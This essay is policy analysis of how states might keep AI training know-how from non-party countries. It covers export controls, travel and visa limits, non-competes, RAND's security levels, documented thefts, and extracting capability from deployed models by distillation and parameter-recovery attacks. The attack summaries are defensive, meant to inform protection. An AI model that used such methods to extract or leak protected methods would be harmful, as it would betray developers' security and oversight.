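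In June 2026 the United States briefly used export controls to restrict access to finished AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June.

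Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the letter was lawful. The deemed-export rule applies when someone releases technology or source code, and a person who uses a model over the internet sees neither its code nor its weights. The rule fits know-how much better, because an engineer who explains an unpublished training method to a foreign colleague is plainly releasing technology. Mayer Brown notes that the letter also cited the Commerce Department's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The department might therefore be able to restrict private transfers of a specific training method at very short notice. However, none of these American measures controlled training methods.

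China has controlled the export of some algorithms since August 2020, when it added technology for personalized recommendations to its catalogue of restricted technologies. A company needs a licence to transfer a restricted technology abroad, which gave the government a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's algorithm. The catalogue covers transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, but it is less clear whether it stops someone from publishing a paper. The controls China proposed in October 2026 could extend to the weights of its most capable models.

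China also has new trade-secret rules. OODA Loop's *China Adds Data and AI to Trade Secret Rules to Block Leaks* reports that they cover data and algorithms and require companies to limit access to files by rank, hide sensitive details and track what users do. Chinese state television called the rules the first such protection in Chinese law, but the Supreme People's Court had already included algorithms and data among possible trade secrets in 2020. Trade-secret law helps a company whose employee takes a method to a rival, but it does not stop the company from publishing its own methods, as many Chinese developers do.

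The Chinese government could probably stop its AI developers from sharing efficiency improvements by using the law on state secrets, which covers science and technology and binds every citizen. A company there would have little chance of overturning such a decision in court. China could therefore silence its developers more easily than the United States could.

The European Union controls technology through its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which applies to electronic transfers as well as physical exports. The regulation exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain, and its main control list has no general entry for AI training methods. Member states can add their own controls on public security grounds. The EU's AI Act gives developers a modest incentive to publish, because it exempts many open-source models from some of its documentation requirements.

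### Deciding which ideas to control

Many people doubt that officials could pick out the right ideas. In 2018 BIS asked the public which emerging technologies it should control. Its list of candidates included neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision and natural language processing, which make up most of modern AI. BIS never adopted controls that broad. Caputo expects the task to get harder as progress comes to depend less on scale, because regulators will face more developers with more varied approaches. He thinks this makes their rules more likely to be either ineffective or overbearing.

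Officials may also misuse such powers or use them carelessly. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its current criteria for secrecy orders, so the public could not tell what they covered. The House Committee on Government Operations found that agencies had been able to keep orders in force for 27 years without review because President Truman's 1950 declaration of emergency was still in effect. The letter to Anthropic relied partly on a provision about foreign military intelligence, yet it applied to every foreigner. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. With similar powers over research, an official could delay a critic's paper or protect a favoured company from a rival's disclosure.

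A narrow definition would reduce both dangers, and BIS has written one before. In January 2020 it controlled exports of software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images, but only software with four specified features. It used a temporary category in which controls lapse after a year unless BIS extends them or makes them permanent. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use the same category for AI models once it identifies which technical parameters matter.

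A law on efficiency know-how could cover only unpublished methods that took more than, say, 10²² FLOP to develop and that cut the compute for a large training run by at least a third. A company that had used that much compute on experiments would usually know how much its method saved, so officials would not have to guess from a small test. By Barnett's estimates, at least seven of the eight innovations from 2024 in his catalogue would have exceeded the FLOP threshold, but about half of the full catalogue, including the transformer, would have fallen below it. A threshold low enough to cover the transformer would also cover a great deal of university research.

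Congress could limit abuse by adding a deadline for decisions, a right to go to court and an expiry date. The first two would address the objections of the judges who ruled for Bernstein, though a ban on publishing a paper might still be an unconstitutional prior restraint. A restriction could also end as soon as somebody else published the method, similar to how the 2025 export control on model weights excluded models that open models had overtaken. Open developers are only a few months behind the leaders, so many restrictions would end that way within a year.

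## Controls on where researchers travel and work

The people who developed a method still know it even if the parties ban its publication. The parties could therefore try to control where these people go, or give them good enough reasons to stay.

### How many people matter

People also carry tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found that no team succeeded using published papers alone, and that every successful team had personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) writes that a thief with the designs for the most advanced chipmaking lithography machine would struggle to build one, and that keeping it running takes decades of experience. He adds that companies are now digitizing this kind of experience for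 AI agents, which makes it easier to steal.

Travel controls are most effective at slowing the spread of tacit knowledge. They don't stop a researcher from sending a one-sentence insight abroad in a text message. A Singapore-based analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less, and says that "what stops moving is the tacit layer".

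The number of people to control depends on how broadly the parties apply the controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The estimate of a few hundred rests partly on an interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who would have trusted fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. To estimate technical staff, they added up the contributors to six models, got 2,708, and nearly doubled it to allow for companies such as Anthropic that publish no comparable list. Such lists can overcount technical staff. According to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a translation of an article in The Economist, the contributors to GPT-5 included marketing and design staff.

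The chance that a short insight stays secret depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each of them has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each year of passing it to a non-party. If 300 people know it, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. If 5,000 people know it, the chance is below 1%. A control that made each of the 5,000 ten times less likely to pass it on would raise the chance of secrecy to 61%, as would telling only 500 people. Tacit knowledge spreads less easily, because one emigrant can explain a method but probably can't run a large cluster alone.

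### Where researchers train, work and move

The best recent data come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), in which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the figures below come from InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), which puts that group at about 40% of the conference's authors. The exact shares working in each country come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

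| Share of researchers in the sample | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Took a first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China, among those with a first degree from there | 57% | 69% |

Only 13% of the 2025 sample earned their first degree in the United States. In The Economist's smaller sample of nearly 4,000 authors, China's share of first degrees was somewhat lower, at 51%. That sample also shows how much American institutions depend on Chinese researchers, since about 35% of the authors working there had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States.

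Chinese AI researchers who settle in the United States have mostly stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three worked elsewhere. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, which also draws on The Economist, reports that the share of Chinese researchers returning from abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. These returnees probably include many people who went home straight after a degree.

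Few foreigners move to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, although China offers a special visa and generous grants. Outside the two countries, Ma and Yang see the rest of Asia's share growing and Europe's shrinking, but The Economist's figures show the rest of Asia flat at around 18% of authors.

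Conference authorship is an imperfect measure of who knows the valuable secrets. The leading American companies publish little about their best models, so the sample may miss many of their staff. Some of the apparent American decline may only reflect how little these companies publish.

Still, the usefulness of these controls depends heavily on whether China joins. If China and the United States both join, about three quarters of the sample work in party states. Controls on movement between the two countries would then do little to keep know-how from non-parties, although each government might retain them because it distrusts the other. If China stays out, two fifths of the sample already work in a non-party state, so the parties would gain little by reducing the number of researchers who go there. They would have to concentrate on the few who know something that researchers in China do not.

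### Exit bans and passports

China has gone furthest in controlling its own researchers. In early 2025, according to American press reports, DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff, and the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised, but not ordered, leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reported that China had tightened its rules and begun to require some AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get government approval before travelling abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and on executives of state firms, some of whom have to hand in their passports. Officials were now also restricting people at private companies, selecting them for their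 importance to the country regardless of rank. Separately, officials barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China during an investigation into its sale to Meta.

*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by September the approval rule covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Both Bloomberg stories rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the rule affects.

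A related set of Chinese travel rules came into force on 15 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that citizens who break the rules on importing and exporting technology may be barred from leaving China. Those who do something illegal abroad may be barred for six months to three years after they return. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. Export controls that China proposed in October could widen the reach of the travel rules. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) reports that the controls would also cover the expertise a foreign company needs to copy a Chinese system.

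It is too early to say whether these measures work. The share of China-trained researchers who work in China had already reached 69% in the 2025 sample, before the approval rule took effect. Ma and Yang think the share probably rose because of better opportunities in China and American barriers to entry. Bloomberg suggests that the travel rule may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Young engineers know few secrets, so little know-how would leave China with them.

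Exit bans also conflict with the right to leave one's country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state restrict this right to protect national security, but only by law and where necessary. In 1999 the United Nations committee that interprets the covenant said a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets. The United States has ratified the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

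In 2006, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for refusing a passport to a former employee of a missile design bureau. The judges observed that he could pass on what he knew without going abroad. The same objection applies to an exit ban on people who know an insight that can be explained briefly. A ban makes more sense for stopping someone from spending two years building a training team abroad.

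American courts would probably allow travel restrictions on some individuals but not a general ban. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), it struck down a law that denied passports to members of communist organizations, partly because it applied regardless of what each person knew and why they wanted to travel. A rule covering all 5,000 technical staff would have the same fault.

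### Visa limits

A state can also stop foreigners from coming to learn. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military. Before that, proposals for a complete ban and long delays in renewing visas left many Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees.

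The 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed allow a rough test of such limits. If the United States had refused entry to all of them and they had all worked in China instead, China would have had 100 researchers without American experience, rather than the ten who returned with it. On this crude count, the refusals would have hurt China only if American experience made each returnee more than ten times as useful. The United States would also have lost the 87 who stayed.

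A single researcher who returns home could be very useful, however. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded the AI company Moonshot in 2023, which has published methods that developers anywhere can use. One person can also teach an insight to a whole company, so a limit that stops nine out of ten of the people who know it may only delay its spread. But Yang trained at a university that published its work, and much of what he learned there was available to anyone. The case for visa limits is stronger for jobs at companies that keep their methods secret than for university places.

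Under a halt, the parties would need fewer AI researchers, so they would lose less by turning foreigners away, but every researcher they turned away could still work on AI in a non-party. In a November 2026 Washington Post article summarized by 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), Ma called for repealing the American entry limits, arguing that the United States owes much of its rapid progress to Chinese talent. Lohn also recommends admitting more foreign students and researchers. Both want the United States to win a race, but a government that wanted to keep talent away from a non-party could also argue for admitting more foreigners.

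### Deemed-export licences

The deemed-export rule restricts what colleagues may show a foreigner but doesn't bar the foreigner from the country. Whether an employer needs a licence to share a given technology depends on the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The rule exempts American permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Since 2011, employers have had to state on many work-visa petitions whether the job requires such a licence.

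The deemed export rule works better for a specific machine or file than for a daily exchange of ideas. If the Commerce Department listed unpublished training methods, a company would have to get a license for each foreign employee or keep them out of meetings, chat threads and code that involve the methods. An advisory committee to the department concluded in 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose and recommended replacing it, but the department kept it.

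Nationality is also a poor guide to who will leak. Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, was born in New York. A strict nationality rule would have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. In 2005 the US Commerce Department considered basing licences on country of birth, which would have affected many people who had since become citizens of friendly countries. It dropped the idea after universities objected.

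Employers may go further than the law requires, because refusing to hire a foreigner is easier than applying for a licence. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export law forbade hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025. Suspicion also affects people who already have jobs. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. A rule based on what each person can access would avoid much of this, and would also cover citizens like Hall.

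### Notice periods and lifetime secrecy

Companies already use contracts to slow the movement of know-how. A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. A long notice period has a similar effect if the employer keeps paying the person but cuts off access to new work. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years, with compensation. California, where many leading American companies are based, refuses to enforce almost all non-competes.

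An insight can lose its value during a year of paid leave, since open developers often catch up with a leading model in four to seven months. If people were the only route by which methods reached a non-party, a year's leave would delay the non-party in the worked example by about nine months. If a tenth of the 5,000 technical staff left each year and each received $1 million for staying idle, the leave would cost a modest $500 million a year. The weakness is that a court in London can't stop someone from starting work in a non-party, so the employer can only stop the payments or sue for damages.

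Evidence from Michigan suggests that non-competes keep some inventors with their employers and drive others out of state. Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there then changed employers about 8% less often than they otherwise would have. In a later study with Jasjit Singh, Marx and Fleming found that non-competes also pushed inventors to move to states that did not enforce them, and that this effect was strongest for inventors whose work was most influential. If an agreement covered only some countries, its restrictions on researchers could likewise push them to countries outside it.

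Governments can require secrecy for life, as the United States does of people who see classified information, and the parties could require the same of anyone who learns an important training method. But these agreements cover information, not the general skill a foreign employer may want. In 2022 the British government revealed that up to 30 of its former military pilots had gone to train Chinese forces, some for about £240,000 a year. It said the recruitment broke no existing British law, and it later tightened the law. An AI engineer could likewise teach a foreign team to run a large cluster without disclosing any secret.

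After former intelligence staff helped the United Arab Emirates hack its critics, Congress in 2022 barred people leaving certain intelligence jobs from working for foreign governments for 30 months. A similar rule for the few hundred people with the broadest access to AI methods would be much easier to defend than an exit ban, because these researchers could still travel, see their families and take other jobs. The rule would need to cover work for private companies as well as governments.

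### Paying people to stay

The best-known attempt to stop dangerous expertise from spreading by paying the people who had it began after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, and the centre paid the scientists directly, free of Russian tax, for the projects it approved. It supported tens of thousands of people over two decades. The United States also offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with weapons or other high-technology expertise, under a 1992 law that Scher and colleagues cite.

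The main evidence that the grants worked comes from Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, who surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists in the early 2000s. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no significant difference. However, the survey measured only what people said they would consider, and scientists who won Western grants may already have had better prospects or more sympathy for the West.

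Some people left anyway. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert who had worked in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. The press identified him as a veteran of a Soviet weapons laboratory, though he denied helping Iran to build a bomb. Money can also go to the wrong people. In 2007 American auditors found that more than half of the scientists paid by a similar Energy Department programme did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The arrangement also needed Russia's cooperation as host, and when Russia withdrew in 2015, the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

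Paying AI researchers not to work for non-parties would cost far more than paying Soviet physicists, whose salaries had collapsed. The annual cost would be $1.5 billion for 300 key people at $5 million each, $5 billion for 5,000 people at $1 million each, or $14 billion for 70,000 people at $200,000 each. Governments could afford either of the first two. A non-party could still outbid the parties for a few researchers, and those few may be enough to transfer an insight.

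The United States recruited German rocket engineers after 1945 both to gain their skills and to keep them from the Soviet Union, but it largely failed at the second aim. The programme, first called Overcast and later Paperclip, brought over more than 1,600 German specialists, and Wernher von Braun's team went on to build the rocket that took astronauts to the moon. Scher and colleagues cite the programme as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. However, Soviet forces deported more than 2,000 other German specialists in October 1946, including a rocket group led by Helmut Gröttrup, one of von Braun's former assistants. Soviet engineers studied German hardware, flew a copy of the V-2 missile in 1948 and tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the Americans had a successful one. The Soviets kept Gröttrup's group away from their most important work and sent its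 members home in the 1950s, so they may not have needed its help for long.

Paperclip also raised a moral problem, because officials played down the Nazi records of some recruits, including men connected with the factory where forced labourers died building the V-2. Parties that bid for people with dangerous AI skills might face a milder version of the same problem, because they would be rewarding those who had been most willing to do the work the agreement bans.

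Pay is only part of what attracts researchers. Ma told an interviewer that Chinese salaries are now fairly close to those in Silicon Valley, and according to Sheehan and Zhuang, people can now do frontier research in China without working in a second language. A halt would stop researchers in states that joined the agreement from doing frontier work, and a state outside it could offer them that work. Chip controls would make the offer less attractive, since few people who have worked with tens of thousands of chips would want to move somewhere with a few hundred.

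### Driving away the people who know most

A control meant to keep know-how in can instead send an expert to a non-party, which is the worst outcome for the parties. This happened with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who co-founded the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. After they let him go in 1955, he became a leader of China's missile programme, which tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

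The delay made his knowledge of particular American projects less useful, but China needed someone who could organize research and train engineers, and he could still do both. A five-year exit ban on an AI researcher would probably work the same way. Nearly all the secret training methods the researcher knew would lose their value before the ban ended. The researcher would still know how to build a laboratory, though, and might be angry enough about the ban to build one for a state outside the agreement.

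Even the prospect of a control can make people leave. In July 1961, as East Germans began to fear their government would close the border in Berlin, about 30,000 fled to the West. Negotiations over an AI agreement could last months, and researchers who expected them to end in an exit ban would have a strong reason to leave before it began. Paid notice periods are less likely to cause a rush if companies write them into contracts beforehand, because someone who resigns early still has to serve the notice.

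## Espionage, insider leaks and copying from deployed models

A researcher can pass a method to a non-party without emigrating or changing jobs, and a foreign intelligence service may be able to steal it without the researcher's cooperation. RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights is the most detailed public account of how such leaks and thefts could happen and what a company would have to do to prevent them.

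Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based it largely on the opinions of 20 experts. Ten of them met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. The experts judged which attack methods were feasible for five classes of adversary, from amateurs to the most capable states, and which defences would stop them. The RAND team converted their yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and interviewed eight experts individually.

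### Ways to steal an insight

The study lists 44 attack methods in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorized code or using someone else's password. The other five are attacks on AI software, human intelligence (bribing, deceiving or planting employees), surveillance of devices and networks, physical intrusion, and attacks through suppliers.

RAND had already identified 38 of the 44 attack vectors in its earlier study of model weights. Most of the six new ones exist because people can talk about an insight or see it on a screen. A spy might draw a researcher into conversation at a conference, approach a former employee or read a laptop over someone's shoulder. These methods would not work for stealing model weights, which can fill a file of several terabytes.

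The experts thought several attacks were feasible for every class of adversary, even an amateur with $1,000. These included using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, deceiving staff, learning secrets from former employees and tampering with open-source software that a company uses. Such attacks mostly succeed because of human error and poor procedures. Workshop participants considered human intelligence the most serious threat, and they counted accidental leaks by employees as part of it. Some also worried about companies' own AI tools. For example, a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show an engineer a method that another team is supposed to keep to itself.

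Nobody has tested these opinions against real attacks on AI companies. Most of the 20 experts worked in security, and only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge how a thief would get in than how researchers share their work. Professional background also affected the answers. Participants from intelligence mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielded buildings essential against a major state, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

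### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of security, one for each class of adversary. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and assumes that the company also protects its model weights.

| Level | Adversary | Main additions | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on networks and important devices | Very little |
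| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, staff training, exit procedures, informal limits on sharing | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a malicious insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring of behaviour, a ban on personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million, typical of a leading state's routine operations | Networks cut off from the internet, separate encryption for each compartment, two-person access, shielded rooms | Strict rules on foreign travel, remote work, publications and personal relationships |
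| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion, for a major state's highest priorities | Isolated facilities, government-style clearances, separate suppliers for each compartment | No remote work, tighter travel limits, possibly living on site |

A compartment is a group of insights that only listed people may see. The RAND team illustrates how compartments work with a fictional Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how that data affects another team's unusually cheap training recipe. At a company with almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, she looks up the recipe in the other team's files, as any employee could. At level 2, the other team's leader sends her a summary instead.

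From level 3 the rules no longer depend on the team leader's discretion. A cleared colleague prepares a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques, and software records the transfer and looks for suspicious patterns of requests. At level 4 two people have to approve the transfer, and Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two of the people who do write the summary inside a secure building, a security officer checks it, and someone carries it to her on a storage device.

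According to the study, companies should manage the first two levels with little trouble. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors already do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers work and might require government help, and the buildings and vetting programmes could take years to set up. Level 5 also restricts the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, although many researchers in the field come from abroad.

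RAND makes weaker claims about protection against stronger adversaries. It says levels 1 to 4 will "likely" stop all or most of the adversaries they are meant to stop, but that level 5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

### Known thefts

The best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

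In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September he was sentenced to a year less a day, fined $25,000 and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

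Ding took designs and specifications for Google's AI chips and networking cards, and for the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The Justice Department's list includes no training recipes or model architectures. The software designs could have helped a state with few chips get more work out of them, but they would not reduce the number of FLOP a model needs. The theft doesn't seem to have helped anyone much. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Ding's lawyers told the court that Zhisuan was defunct.

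The case is more worrying as evidence about security. Ding moved files for about a year at Google, which Aschenbrenner thinks probably has the best security of any AI developer, even though bulky secrets should be the easiest to protect. He avoided immediate detection by copying the material into ordinary documents before uploading it. Prosecutors say that while Ding was in China, an intern scanned his badge to make it look as if he was in the office. The deemed-export rule would not have stopped Google from showing him the material, because he had become a US permanent resident in 2021.

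Court cases probably give a distorted picture of what thieves take. Prosecutors need evidence such as copied files, and an engineer who remembers a training trick and mentions it to a friend leaves no such evidence. The same bias affects civil cases. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. That case did concern AI models, but the alleged beneficiary was an American competitor.

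In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. This is the closest public example of stolen methods, and it never reached a court. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) counts what the hacker took as algorithmic secrets. Toner runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and was on OpenAI's board at the time of the breach. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in 2024, reported that OpenAI had not told the FBI because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

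Suppliers and simple mistakes can also expose know-how. Toner describes how hackers took four terabytes of data in April 2026 from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies. The previous month, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Lohn notes that the code included a routine meant to poison models that copy the product, so the leak also revealed one of the company's defences.

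Prosecution does little to deter the state that benefits from the theft. Bloomberg's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in US Criminal Trade Secrets Case* reports that the United States has convicted many individuals of passing technology to China but has rarely prosecuted Chinese companies. In 2024, a judge acquitted the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in a case over memory-chip designs from the American company Micron, although Jinhua's Taiwanese partner had already pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft.

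### What a deployed model gives away

Anyone who can use a model can learn from it without breaking in. Its speed and price give a rough idea of its size. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact width and entire final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in ordinary usage fees. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this attack harder. But width is a minor secret, and the attack didn't reveal the rest of the architecture.

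The answers themselves are much more useful, because they make distillation possible. Most developers distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones.

A model's answers are most useful for copying it when they include its reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, it solved 72.6%. Imitating R1 let the Qwen model skip the long search for good solutions that R1 had already done.

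A much smaller set of examples can also work. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven hours on one. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 57%, helped somewhat by a technique that made it reason for longer. However, the model had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and the examples mainly trained it to apply that.

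Distillation passes on a capability but not the method behind it, so the student's developer doesn't learn how to train a better teacher. Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation, which only speeds up or replaces some stages of training. It therefore helps a non-party get close to the parties' best available model much more than it helps the non-party overtake it. If the parties never offer a model with a dangerous capability, nobody outside can distil that capability.

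Withholding a model gives other states a stronger reason to steal it. Anthropic had not released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, to the public, and Lohn pointed out in April 2026 that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

### The dispute over distillation

In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they had caught outsiders distilling their models. OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described a campaign in which outsiders used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

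In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on a large scale. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025, during peer review of its R1 paper. It said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If that is true, a developer can learn something from a rival's model without opening an account with the rival.

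Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Only the American companies have records of who used their models, and those companies would gain commercially from restrictions on Chinese competitors. Anthropic also had to infer from usage patterns that the exchanges were for training.

Anthropic's figures, if right, suggest that distillation mattered more to some companies than to others. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's total is 16 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used in its Qwen experiment, so it could have made a real difference to post-training, but it could not have replaced pretraining. If all 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3.

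Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, but doubts that it is the main reason they keep up with American ones. She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, and warns against assuming that Chinese progress depends on theft when Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". A state that blocked distillation could therefore find that the lag grew less than it hoped.

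Preventing distillation would also be difficult. A developer can hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, and look for accounts whose activity resembles data collection. But Toner notes that many such measures would also block legitimate customers. Lohn cannot say whether distilling a competitor's model breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage, though he mentions a Senate bill from April 2026 that would make the practice more clearly illegal. For now, the American companies' strongest complaint is that it violates their terms of service.

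### How much time espionage saved the Soviet Union

Soviet spies obtained some of the most closely guarded secrets in history, and historians have had decades to assess how useful those secrets were. Klaus Fuchs handed over his description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its copy in August 1949.

In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. In 1994 the historian David Holloway, who had access to Soviet participants and documents, estimated that it had saved one to two years. The Soviet Union's second bomb, tested in September 1951, gives some support to these estimates. Soviet designers developed it themselves, and it was lighter than their first bomb, a copy of the American one, and almost twice as powerful. They might have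 finished it sooner if they had not been busy with the copy, but they also learned from the first test.

The project badly lacked uranium, and the stolen design did not provide any. In 1945 Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, which the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, later said had saved about a year. That is roughly as much time as the espionage saved, according to a low estimate. Chips are the equivalent in AI, and a state with too few of them would still have too few after stealing know-how.

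Secrecy inside the Soviet project also reduced the benefit of spying. Few people besides Kurchatov could see the intelligence, and Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief who oversaw the work, feared that some of it was false. Scientists repeated many measurements without knowing that a spy had already supplied the answer. An AI team could test a stolen method in days, so theft would probably save it a larger share of the work.

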